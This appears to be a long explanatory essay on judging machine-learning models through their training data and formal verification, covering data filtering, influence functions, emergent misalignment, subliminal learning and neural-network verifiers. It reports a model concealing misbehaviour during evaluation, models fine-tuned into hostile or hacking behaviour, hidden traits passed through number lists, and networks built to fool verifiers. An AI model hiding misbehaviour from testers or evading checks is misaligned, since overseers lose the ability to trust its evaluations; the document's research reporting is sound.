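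METR encountered a version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less in tests, since that model could have learned either to behave better or to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't show which, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

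## What can be concluded from the training data?

Nobody can read a large model's parameters, and a good score on held-out data can mislead, but engineers can also examine the training data. They can describe an image by a few attributes, such as the weather and time of day, but have no such description for a parameter. They can change the data too. If a detector misses pedestrians at night, they can collect more night images, while nobody would know which of its 7.5 million parameters to adjust.

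Some engineers therefore treat data as a counterpart to source code. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) states that data replace code "to some extent". It cites the software researcher Christian Kästner's view of a model as a specification learned from training data, which can be wrong even if the training program has no bugs. How much we can conclude from the data depends on how tightly they determine what the model does. Recent experiments suggest that the data determine a model's knowledge fairly well but its behavior much less well.

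### Data as a specification

Splitting data at random makes the training and test sets resemble each other, but it doesn't relate either set to the conditions in which the model will work. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae) proposes using data as a specification. The developer and the customer first agree on a description of the working conditions and collect test data that match it. The test data serve as the requirements specification. Engineers then assemble whatever training data will produce the required results, and these serve as the design specification. The two sets can contain different proportions of each condition. If the model does badly on rainy nights, engineers can add many examples of them to the training data and still keep them rare in the test data.

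Their example is a classifier that tells pedestrians from vehicles. The specification first sets the share of test images for each condition:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 40% | 30% |
| Rainy | 20% | 10% |

Each of the four cells then gets its own confusion matrix, a table of how often the model is allowed to mistake one class for the other. On a fine day, the model has to recognise 90% of pedestrians and may take the other 10% for vehicles, and it has to recognise 80% of vehicles and may take the other 20% for pedestrians. On a rainy night, it has to recognise 85% of each. Kuwajima and colleagues reason that fine days bring many pedestrians and rainy nights many vehicles, so each class gets priority where it is common.

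Setting a separate target for each condition prevents a good average from hiding poor accuracy in one of them. If a model is right 95% of the time in three conditions and 35% of the time on rainy nights, and rainy nights make up 10% of cases, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 35% = 89%. But if only 500 of 10,000 test images show pedestrians on rainy nights, Hoeffding's margin for those images is about 6 points, more than the difference between the day and night targets.

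The training data are a design specification only in a loose sense. Kuwajima and colleagues know of no standard process for designing them. They mention earlier advice to add data when the training error is low and the test error is high, but it doesn't specify which data to add. They also discuss the principle "change anything, change everything". Replacing one part of a bridge leaves the other parts unchanged, but retraining a model after a small change to its data can alter its behaviour anywhere, as a single training step did to the nine-parameter edge detector. New night images may therefore cause new errors on daytime images, so the team has to test every cell again.

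### Coverage and documentation

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of attributes. BDD100K, a public driving dataset, labels at least three kinds of weather, two times of day and six kinds of scene, which makes at least 36 cells. Ten attributes with three values each make 59,049 cells, and 1,000 images per cell would require about 59 million images.

One way to reduce this number is to check only two attributes at a time. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 405 combinations to cover. Each image covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all. Kuwajima and colleagues point to a measure called quantitative projection coverage as a way to handle the growth in combinations. Checking pairs can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a child in the rain at night.

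A team can also count how many known hazards its test data include. CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of things that can go wrong in computer vision, had 1,469 entries in 2019. It suggests giving the critical ones more weight.

Like a stress test, a coverage check covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. A coverage table for the chest X-rays in the pneumonia study would probably have had rows for age and sex, but not for the letter that technicians place in the image, which helped the network identify the hospital.

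A reviewer also needs information that the examples don't contain. Dataset documentation records where the examples came from, who labelled them and under what instructions, and which ones the team left out. Omissions matter because a rule for selecting pictures moved scores on the new ImageNet test set by 14 points. Kuwajima and colleagues would also record the model's structure, the training settings and the random seed, so that others could repeat the training. With good records, a reviewer can check for specific faults, such as images of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

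Documentation goes out of date when conditions change, and Kuwajima and colleagues describe a monitor that might help. After training, it records which units in the network are active on familiar data. In use, it raises an alarm when an input produces a pattern of activity it has not recorded. This detects unfamiliar inputs without anyone listing the attributes, but an alarm doesn't show whether the output is wrong.

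### Tracing an output back to its examples

Coverage describes a dataset as a whole, while data attribution tries to find which training examples were responsible for a particular output. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines an example's influence as how much giving it more or less weight in training changes some measurable behaviour, such as the probability of an answer. The obvious way to measure this is to retrain the model without the example, but doing so for each of a million examples takes a million training runs.

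Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. For example, a made-up model has one parameter, θ, and outputs θ for every input. The training answers are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared error. Training sets θ to the average, 3. If we remove the 6 and retrain, θ becomes 1.5, a change of −1.5.

The influence function estimates this change from the trained model alone. It needs the slope of the loss on the removed example, which is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature of the average loss, meaning how fast its slope changes with θ, which is 1. With n examples,

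change in θ ≈ slope / (n × curvature) = −3 / (3 × 1) = −1

The estimate is a third too small because the method treats the removal as a tiny change, but here it removes one of only three examples. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

In a network, the slope is a list with one number per parameter, and the curvature is a table with one number for every pair of parameters. For SMIRK's detector, that table would have about 56 trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of a network. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual shortcuts. Some methods approximate the table or compress the slopes, and others follow the model through its training. Another approach retrains the model on many random subsets of the data. *Robust LLM Data Selection via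 Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains methods that ignore the curvature and look for training examples whose slopes resemble the slope on a test example.

Researchers can only check a shortcut properly by doing the retraining that it avoids. The linear datamodeling score, for example, measures how well attribution scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. This takes too much computation for large language models, so many studies only check whether attribution helps with another task, such as selecting good training data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the tail-patch score, which needs less computation and measures how much extra training on the top-ranked examples raises the probability of the output. The paper compares this score with full retraining to show that the score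 is meaningful.

Long documents cause further errors. Most methods score a document by averaging over its tokens, so one relevant sentence in a long document has little effect on the score. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports better results from scoring the tokens separately and combining the highest scores. Repeated facts cause problems even if the model is retrained perfectly without each document. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each gets a score near zero even though the model learned the fact from the ten together.

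*Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence functions on the general text used to train language models, warns that a document may score highly because it shares some feature with the output other than the relevant information. When a model names Paris as the capital of France, for instance, the top document might state that fact, or it might be a similar short sentence about Rome. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that people acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. This would be a serious problem if attribution decided how much data owners get paid. A score is still a useful starting point for debugging, because an engineer can remove the suspicious examples, retrain a small model and see what changes.

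### Removing a subject from the training data

A more direct way to learn how data affect a model is to remove a whole subject and train from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon, using fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in. They filtered the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. A program checked every document against a list of words such as "pathogen" and kept the documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small classifier could then judge the rest, which took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all of the remaining 8%.

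They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They had to choose their test questions carefully, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-choice test. When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

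The researchers also tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times more than models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text soon undid that suppression but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting suitable text would be the harder part.

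Later studies with other subjects support the result. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text and found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, since unwanted passages often occur in otherwise useful pages. With tokens removed, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins made models of protein sequences worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on others.

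If precise knowledge comes from a limited set of documents, and somebody has removed nearly all of them from the training data, the model probably lacks that knowledge. The model can still use the knowledge if it finds it elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as it might if the model could search the web.

Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. They suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a scientific fact, but needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow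 behaviours.

Adding data can have unexpected effects too. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false documents about the removed biology into the training data, expecting to suppress the knowledge further. The filtered models' test scores often rose instead, perhaps because the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### One dataset, many functions

It is easier to show that a model lacks some knowledge than to predict what it will do with the data it had, because many functions can fit the same examples. For instance, the curve y = x + c·x(x − 1) passes through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) for every value of c, but at x = 2 its value is 2 + 2c, which can be any number.

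When many functions fit the training data, the training method and the starting weights determine which one the model learns. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the right answer 5. All weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ changes twice as much as w₁. If the weights start at (0, 0), they end at (1, 2). If they start at (3, 0), they end at (3.4, 0.8). A method that can change only w₂, starting from (0, 0), ends at (0, 2.5). Given the new input (1, 0), the three models output 1, 3.4 and 0.

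The same thing happens in large networks. The different starting points correspond to random seeds, which is how underspecification arises, or to different models fine-tuned on the same data. Changing only some of the weights resembles LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition is the product of a 4,096 by r table and an r by 4,096 table, where r is called the rank. At rank 8, training sets 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

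A training method can even reverse the effect of a document. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) interrupted ordinary training with steps that raised the loss on medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. For a model with a billion parameters, undoing this took over 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. A list of the training documents would include the medical text but would not show that the developers used it to make the model worse at medicine.

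### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that expressed a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Someone who had read all the training examples would probably have predicted only that the model would write insecure code.

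In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of a DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun.

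GPT-4o again showed the effect, but the 12 open models were less consistent. Each was trained twice on the same data with different random seeds, and only two showed the effect in both runs, while three others showed it in one. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill that the data taught. For GPT-4o, taking much smaller training steps removed about three-quarters of the misbehaviour.

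The two consistent models each had more than 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible. All four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also became less aligned after training on insecure code, including one with 397 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues found no clear link with size when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so size may still matter above that.

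Domingues and colleagues measured how far each model moved from its original rate of misbehaviour towards the worst possible rate. Ministral-3-14B moved 57% of the way on average, but it also lost general ability, which can look like misbehaviour. Qwen3.8-27B hardly moved, possibly because LoRA could not change some of its main components. The results also depended on the test. After training on insecure code, the models' average misbehaviour rate was zero on eight questions from the original study, but the broader test showed an increase in discrimination. Each combination had only one training run, which is a weakness given how much the seed affected Schreiber and Goldstein's results.

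Part of the behaviour seems to come from the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal signals on a set of questions before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to the same questions would be afterwards.

Good data do not reliably cancel the effect of bad data either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The misbehaviour almost disappeared on the eight usual questions, but it came back on two of them when the instructions resembled the original coding task. A reviewer who saw only the latest dataset would have no reason to expect the misbehaviour.

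### Preferences hidden in numbers

Unlike insecure code, some training data can change a model's behaviour without looking wrong to a reader. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes a case that Cloud and colleagues found. A "teacher" model, instructed to love an animal such as pandas, continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards anything that is not a properly formatted list. The researchers then fine-tune a "student", another copy of the original model, on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names pandas more often than before.

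The reproduction confirmed this and found larger effects for politicians. Donald Trump appeared in about 0.06% of a Qwen2.5-7B student's answers after it was trained on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after it was trained on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for Trump. The numbers looked normal, and a simple classifier could barely tell a panda teacher's lists from ordinary ones (AUC 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing).

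The effect depends heavily on the student. A Ministral model showed almost none, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants after training on numbers from an elephant-loving teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different model families. For example, a Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo model, and 1.2% of the time after.

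In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning rises and then falls as the LoRA rank increases, and disappears when training can change all the weights. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One group of student models named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from their training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, which seems right for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's models, and the LoRA explanation may not apply there because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even an effect limited to LoRA could cause trouble, because LoRA is so widely used.

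A teacher model can pass on more serious traits than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students trained only on numbers later tried to hack in 58.3% of the games they played. The traits a student picks up are also hard to predict. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often gained more of a related preference than of the one their teacher had. Because the effect depends on where the data came from, a dataset's record should state which model, if any, produced it.

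### Corpora that nobody can read

A person could read the few thousand examples in a typical fine-tuning dataset, but not a pretraining corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small research model on 550 billion tokens, or roughly 400 billion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute, without breaks, would take about 3,000 years.

Programs can search such a corpus, but they make mistakes. If five million documents deal with an unwanted subject and a filter catches 99.9% of them, 5,000 remain. A very small number of planted documents, possibly fewer than 5,000, can give a model a hidden behaviour.

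Outsiders usually can't search the corpus, because many developers keep their data private except for what the law requires them to publish. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues' best evidence about their own models was that long fine-tuning failed to restore the missing knowledge. An outsider can repeat that test only with access to the model's parameters or to a service that fine-tunes it.

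## Can a computer prove what a person cannot follow?

Someone who has a model's parameters can also try to prove what it will do. The earlier proof about the nine-parameter edge detector needed only two cases, so a person could check it in a minute. Larger networks need programs to do the proving, and these have proved properties of networks with millions of parameters. But many of these proofs are narrow. A common kind shows only that small changes to one image don't change the network's answer.

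### Stating the problem

A verification problem consists of a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of forbidden outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition of the task, which is to show that

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

For example, X could contain every image whose pixel values are all within 1/255 of those in a photograph of a pedestrian. S could contain every output in which a label other than "pedestrian" scores highest. The property is then local robustness, meaning the answer stays the same for every input close to the given one.

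A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. It can report that the property holds, report that it fails, or give up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if the property is true whenever the verifier reports that it holds, and complete if the verifier reports that it holds whenever the property is true. Neither is enough alone, because a program that always gives up is sound, and one that always reports "holds" is complete.

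Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs. If a verifier finds an input in X with a forbidden output, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, meaning it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. One NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether any setting of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition has a form like "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true".

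*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that encode such puzzles. One way to build such a network is to make each variable an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition above, a hidden unit computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 if every condition holds.

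Setting every variable to ½ would make all these units zero without making any variable 0 or 1. To prevent this, a second output sums ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) over all the inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

If we now forbid outputs with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, the network can produce a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The networks are also small, with one layer of 700 hidden units for a puzzle with 100 variables and 500 conditions.

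This result, like the earlier ones about explanations, concerns the worst case. Four of the 13 tools in the competition solved all 100 of these puzzles, half of which had no solution.

### Intervals, straight lines and cases

Most verifiers calculate a range that must contain every output a network can produce, rather than the exact set of outputs. If the whole range is allowed, the property holds. The simplest method is interval propagation, which does a forward pass with the lowest and highest possible value of each number. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the range can be much too wide.

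Suppose two hidden units receive the same input x, which is between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them:

z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The true output is always 0. Interval propagation bounds each unit between 0 and 1, so it bounds their difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The range [−1, 1] is correct but too wide to be useful, because the method doesn't track that the two units are always equal. In a large network, thousands of units depend on the same inputs, and the excess width tends to grow from layer to layer.

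A verifier can keep this information by describing each unit with a formula in x instead of two numbers. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) = x, so z = x − x = 0, which is exact.

If x can be anything from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) has a bend at zero and no single straight line matches it. The verifier instead places one line above it and another below. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower one can be αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. The difference z is then at most

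(x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 0, this reaches 1 at x = 1, which is no better than interval propagation. With α = ½, x cancels out and the upper limit is ½. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of −½, so a good choice of slope halves the range. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the tightest range.

To remove the remaining error, the verifier can split the problem into cases. If x is negative, both units output 0, and if x is positive, both output x, so z = 0 in either case. Branch-and-bound does this systematically. It calculates a range and stops if the range is safe. Otherwise it splits the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and calculates a new range for each.

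Every split can double the number of cases, so 60 undecided units could lead to 2⁶⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁸. In practice the ranges often become tight enough after far fewer splits, and graphics processors can handle many cases at once. Some researchers try to save work by first finding out how the network does its task. With unlimited time, branch-and-bound can settle any question about a ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic, but under a time limit it sometimes stops without an answer.

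### Advice for aircraft

The best-known success is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to give its advice. Each has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. A network takes five numbers describing the other aircraft's position and how both aircraft are moving. It scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

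The five inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write properties that are clearly about safety. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network should not advise "clear of conflict". A range for each of the five numbers then defines the set X, and S contains the outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Nobody can write a comparable rule about pedestrians in terms of pixels.

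There are ten such properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. The first attempts took from seconds to days per question, and some never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each question, and three tools answered all 186, the winner often in about two seconds.

The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so in about a quarter of the cases the network could give an output that its engineers had tried to rule out. The counterexamples are still useful because they give the engineers exact positions and speeds at which this happens, so the engineers can decide whether it matters.

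### How the tools did in 2026

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, giving up earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. A tool that guesses would therefore gain points only if it were right more than 15 times for each mistake. All the tools run on rented computers of equal cost. Each benchmark is a group of related questions whose time limits should add up to about six hours at most. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions in total.

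The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the previous year, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions without a recorded mistake. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

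A verifier would probably do worse than 94% on a network chosen at random from those in use. The teams that enter propose many of the benchmarks (the winning team proposed at least seven of the 24) and vote on which ones go into the main track. They also choose their tools' settings, and the organisers would like less of this tuning in future.

The table shows the winner's results on eight of the benchmarks.

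| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photos, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photos, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 (photos) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
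| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detector (YOLO) | unclear | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is by far the largest network here, and the winner proved all 18 properties. Each was about whether small changes to a photograph could change its label. Some allowed changes to only a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 numbers in the image. When only a few pixels can change slightly, most units in the network can't switch between on and off, so there are few cases to consider. The 18 proofs don't cover any other photographs.

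The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but the winner left 77 of the 200 questions unanswered. Transformers multiply signals by one another, and multiplication is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The benchmark uses models with only two or three layers to make verification feasible. The two models classify about 60% and 62% of photos correctly on a ten-category test where ordinary networks exceed 95%. The benchmark also excludes images for which its designers found a counterexample and images that a simple method could handle, so the 123 proofs are out of 200 difficult cases.

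The detector is the closest to SMIRK's pedestrian detector, since both belong to the YOLO family. It takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The property to verify is that at least one box still identifies the object after small changes to the image. The network's size is unclear because the published overview lists up to 37 million parameters and at most 308 inputs, almost exactly the figures for an unrelated benchmark. The input count can't be right, since each image contains 8,112 numbers.

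### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make proofs easier by changing how they train a network. One approach includes the calculated ranges in the loss, so that training favours parameters that keep the ranges narrow. Networks trained this way are less accurate.

One network trained in this way gets 83.5% of test photos right in the same ten-category test. Verification proves that for 66% of the photos, the answer is right and stays right when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255, which are barely visible to a person, gets only 57.2% right, and the proven share is 35.5%.

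Verification is also slow for these networks. α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six of them within 1,000 seconds each. The competition selected 60 questions, including many of the slowest, and the winner answered 38.

### Checking the verifiers

A verifier is software and can have bugs. The organisers marked at least one answer as wrong for eight of the 13 tools, counting missing counterexamples as wrong. An early version of Agate had 955 wrong answers, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. More worryingly, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, while the winner had one.

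These counts are probably too low, since the organisers usually don't know the right answer. In those cases, they can detect a false proof only if someone finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns full points.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called Act claimed to have proved all 200 properties, compared with 123 for the winner, and got full marks. Act may have a better method for these networks, or a bug. It gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to suspect a bug. The results on this benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because its designers had removed nearly all the images with counterexamples. They warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

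One remedy is to use questions with known answers, such as the logic puzzles. Another benchmark contains counterexamples that the designers hid where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. The winner made its only mistake on that benchmark, and NeuralSAT made eight. It would be better if each tool wrote out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program could check it. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

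### When computer arithmetic breaks a proof

Even a verifier without bugs can prove something about the wrong object. Verifiers usually analyse a network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds most results to a fixed number of digits. With rounding, the order of additions can change the answer. In a common format called double precision, with rounding downwards, Szász and colleagues show that

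2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

Double precision cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, so the 1 is lost if the computer adds it to 2⁵³ first. The result also depends on the number format. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which has fewer digits. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may add the parts in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

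An attacker can exploit the rounding in computer arithmetic. Suppose a network contains the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and a later unit reverses the network's decision if the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the formula is safe. In single precision the result is 0, and the network gives the wrong answer on nearly every input. Szász and colleagues built networks whose output depends in this way on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

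Careful verifiers round their ranges outwards, which ensures that the range contains the exact result, but not that it contains every result a different order of additions could produce. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help either, because the deployed network would still round.

This is mainly a danger when someone else supplies the network and knows what hardware it will run on. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trap. Rounding can still matter for networks that nobody has tampered with when an output is very close to the limit. In earlier years, the competition allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as right. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to violate the property exactly before it can overturn another tool's proof. Engineers can avoid the problem in use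 with fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error they can limit in advance.

### A certificate from random noise

For large image networks, the calculated ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Randomised smoothing avoids this by running the network many times instead of analysing its parameters. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

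The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The answer is the label that the network gives most often. If that label would win with probability at least p, where p is more than half, the answer can't change for any image within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

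The formula works because changing the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. This is true regardless of how the network works internally. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the winning label from the others, and the change moves the cloud straight towards it. The label still keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud has moved a distance of exactly R and crosses the boundary.

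Nobody knows p exactly, so we have to estimate it from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.993%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. This gives R = 3.8σ. More copies would increase R only slowly.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unattacked images, while a standard network of the same design gets about 76%. Within a distance of 0.5, one number in the image can change by half its range if the others stay fixed, or all 150,528 can change by 0.0013 each, which is a third of one brightness step.

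This guarantee covers every small change, including those an attacker designs, and it applies to networks too large for other methods. However, it has a small chance of being wrong for each image, and it covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Using it requires running the network thousands of times for each image. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the images harder to recognise.

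### From one image to all inputs

A local proof covers inputs close to one chosen input. An engineer would prefer to know that small changes never change the label, whatever the input. This can't be literally true of any useful classifier, because it must draw a boundary somewhere between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and two almost identical images on either side of that boundary get different labels.

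*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by taking the network's confidence into account. Its property requires the network to give two inputs the same label if they are close together and the network is confident about both. The boundary is then harmless if the network is unsure near it, provided that a person or another system handles the unsure cases. An earlier definition required that a small change never turn a confident answer into a different answer, even an unsure one, and Athavale and colleagues found that sensible networks often failed it.

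This is much harder to prove than a local property, because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network and both inputs can be anywhere. Bounding the runs separately causes the same error as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). For example, a unit might compute 3x in one run and 3y in the other, where x and y are between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.01. If the verifier bounds each run separately, it gets the range [0, 3] for both and has to allow a difference of up to 3. Athavale and colleagues also track the difference itself, which here is 3(x − y) and therefore at most 0.03.

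Their tool can handle networks with one layer of 500 ReLU units or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. The previous best method could handle at most 15 units. Two of the test networks have practical uses, one for identifying particles at the CERN laboratory and one for recognising a person's activity from a wearable device. By comparison, SMIRK's small detector has 191 layers.

### Language models

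With language models, even defining a small change is hard, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid this problem by having a language model turn each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies as safety-relevant or not. One of the two networks, for example, should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine.

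To choose the set X, the designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points in the 30-dimensional space. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but these are points in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces them. Its proofs cover the small network but not the language model in front of it, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

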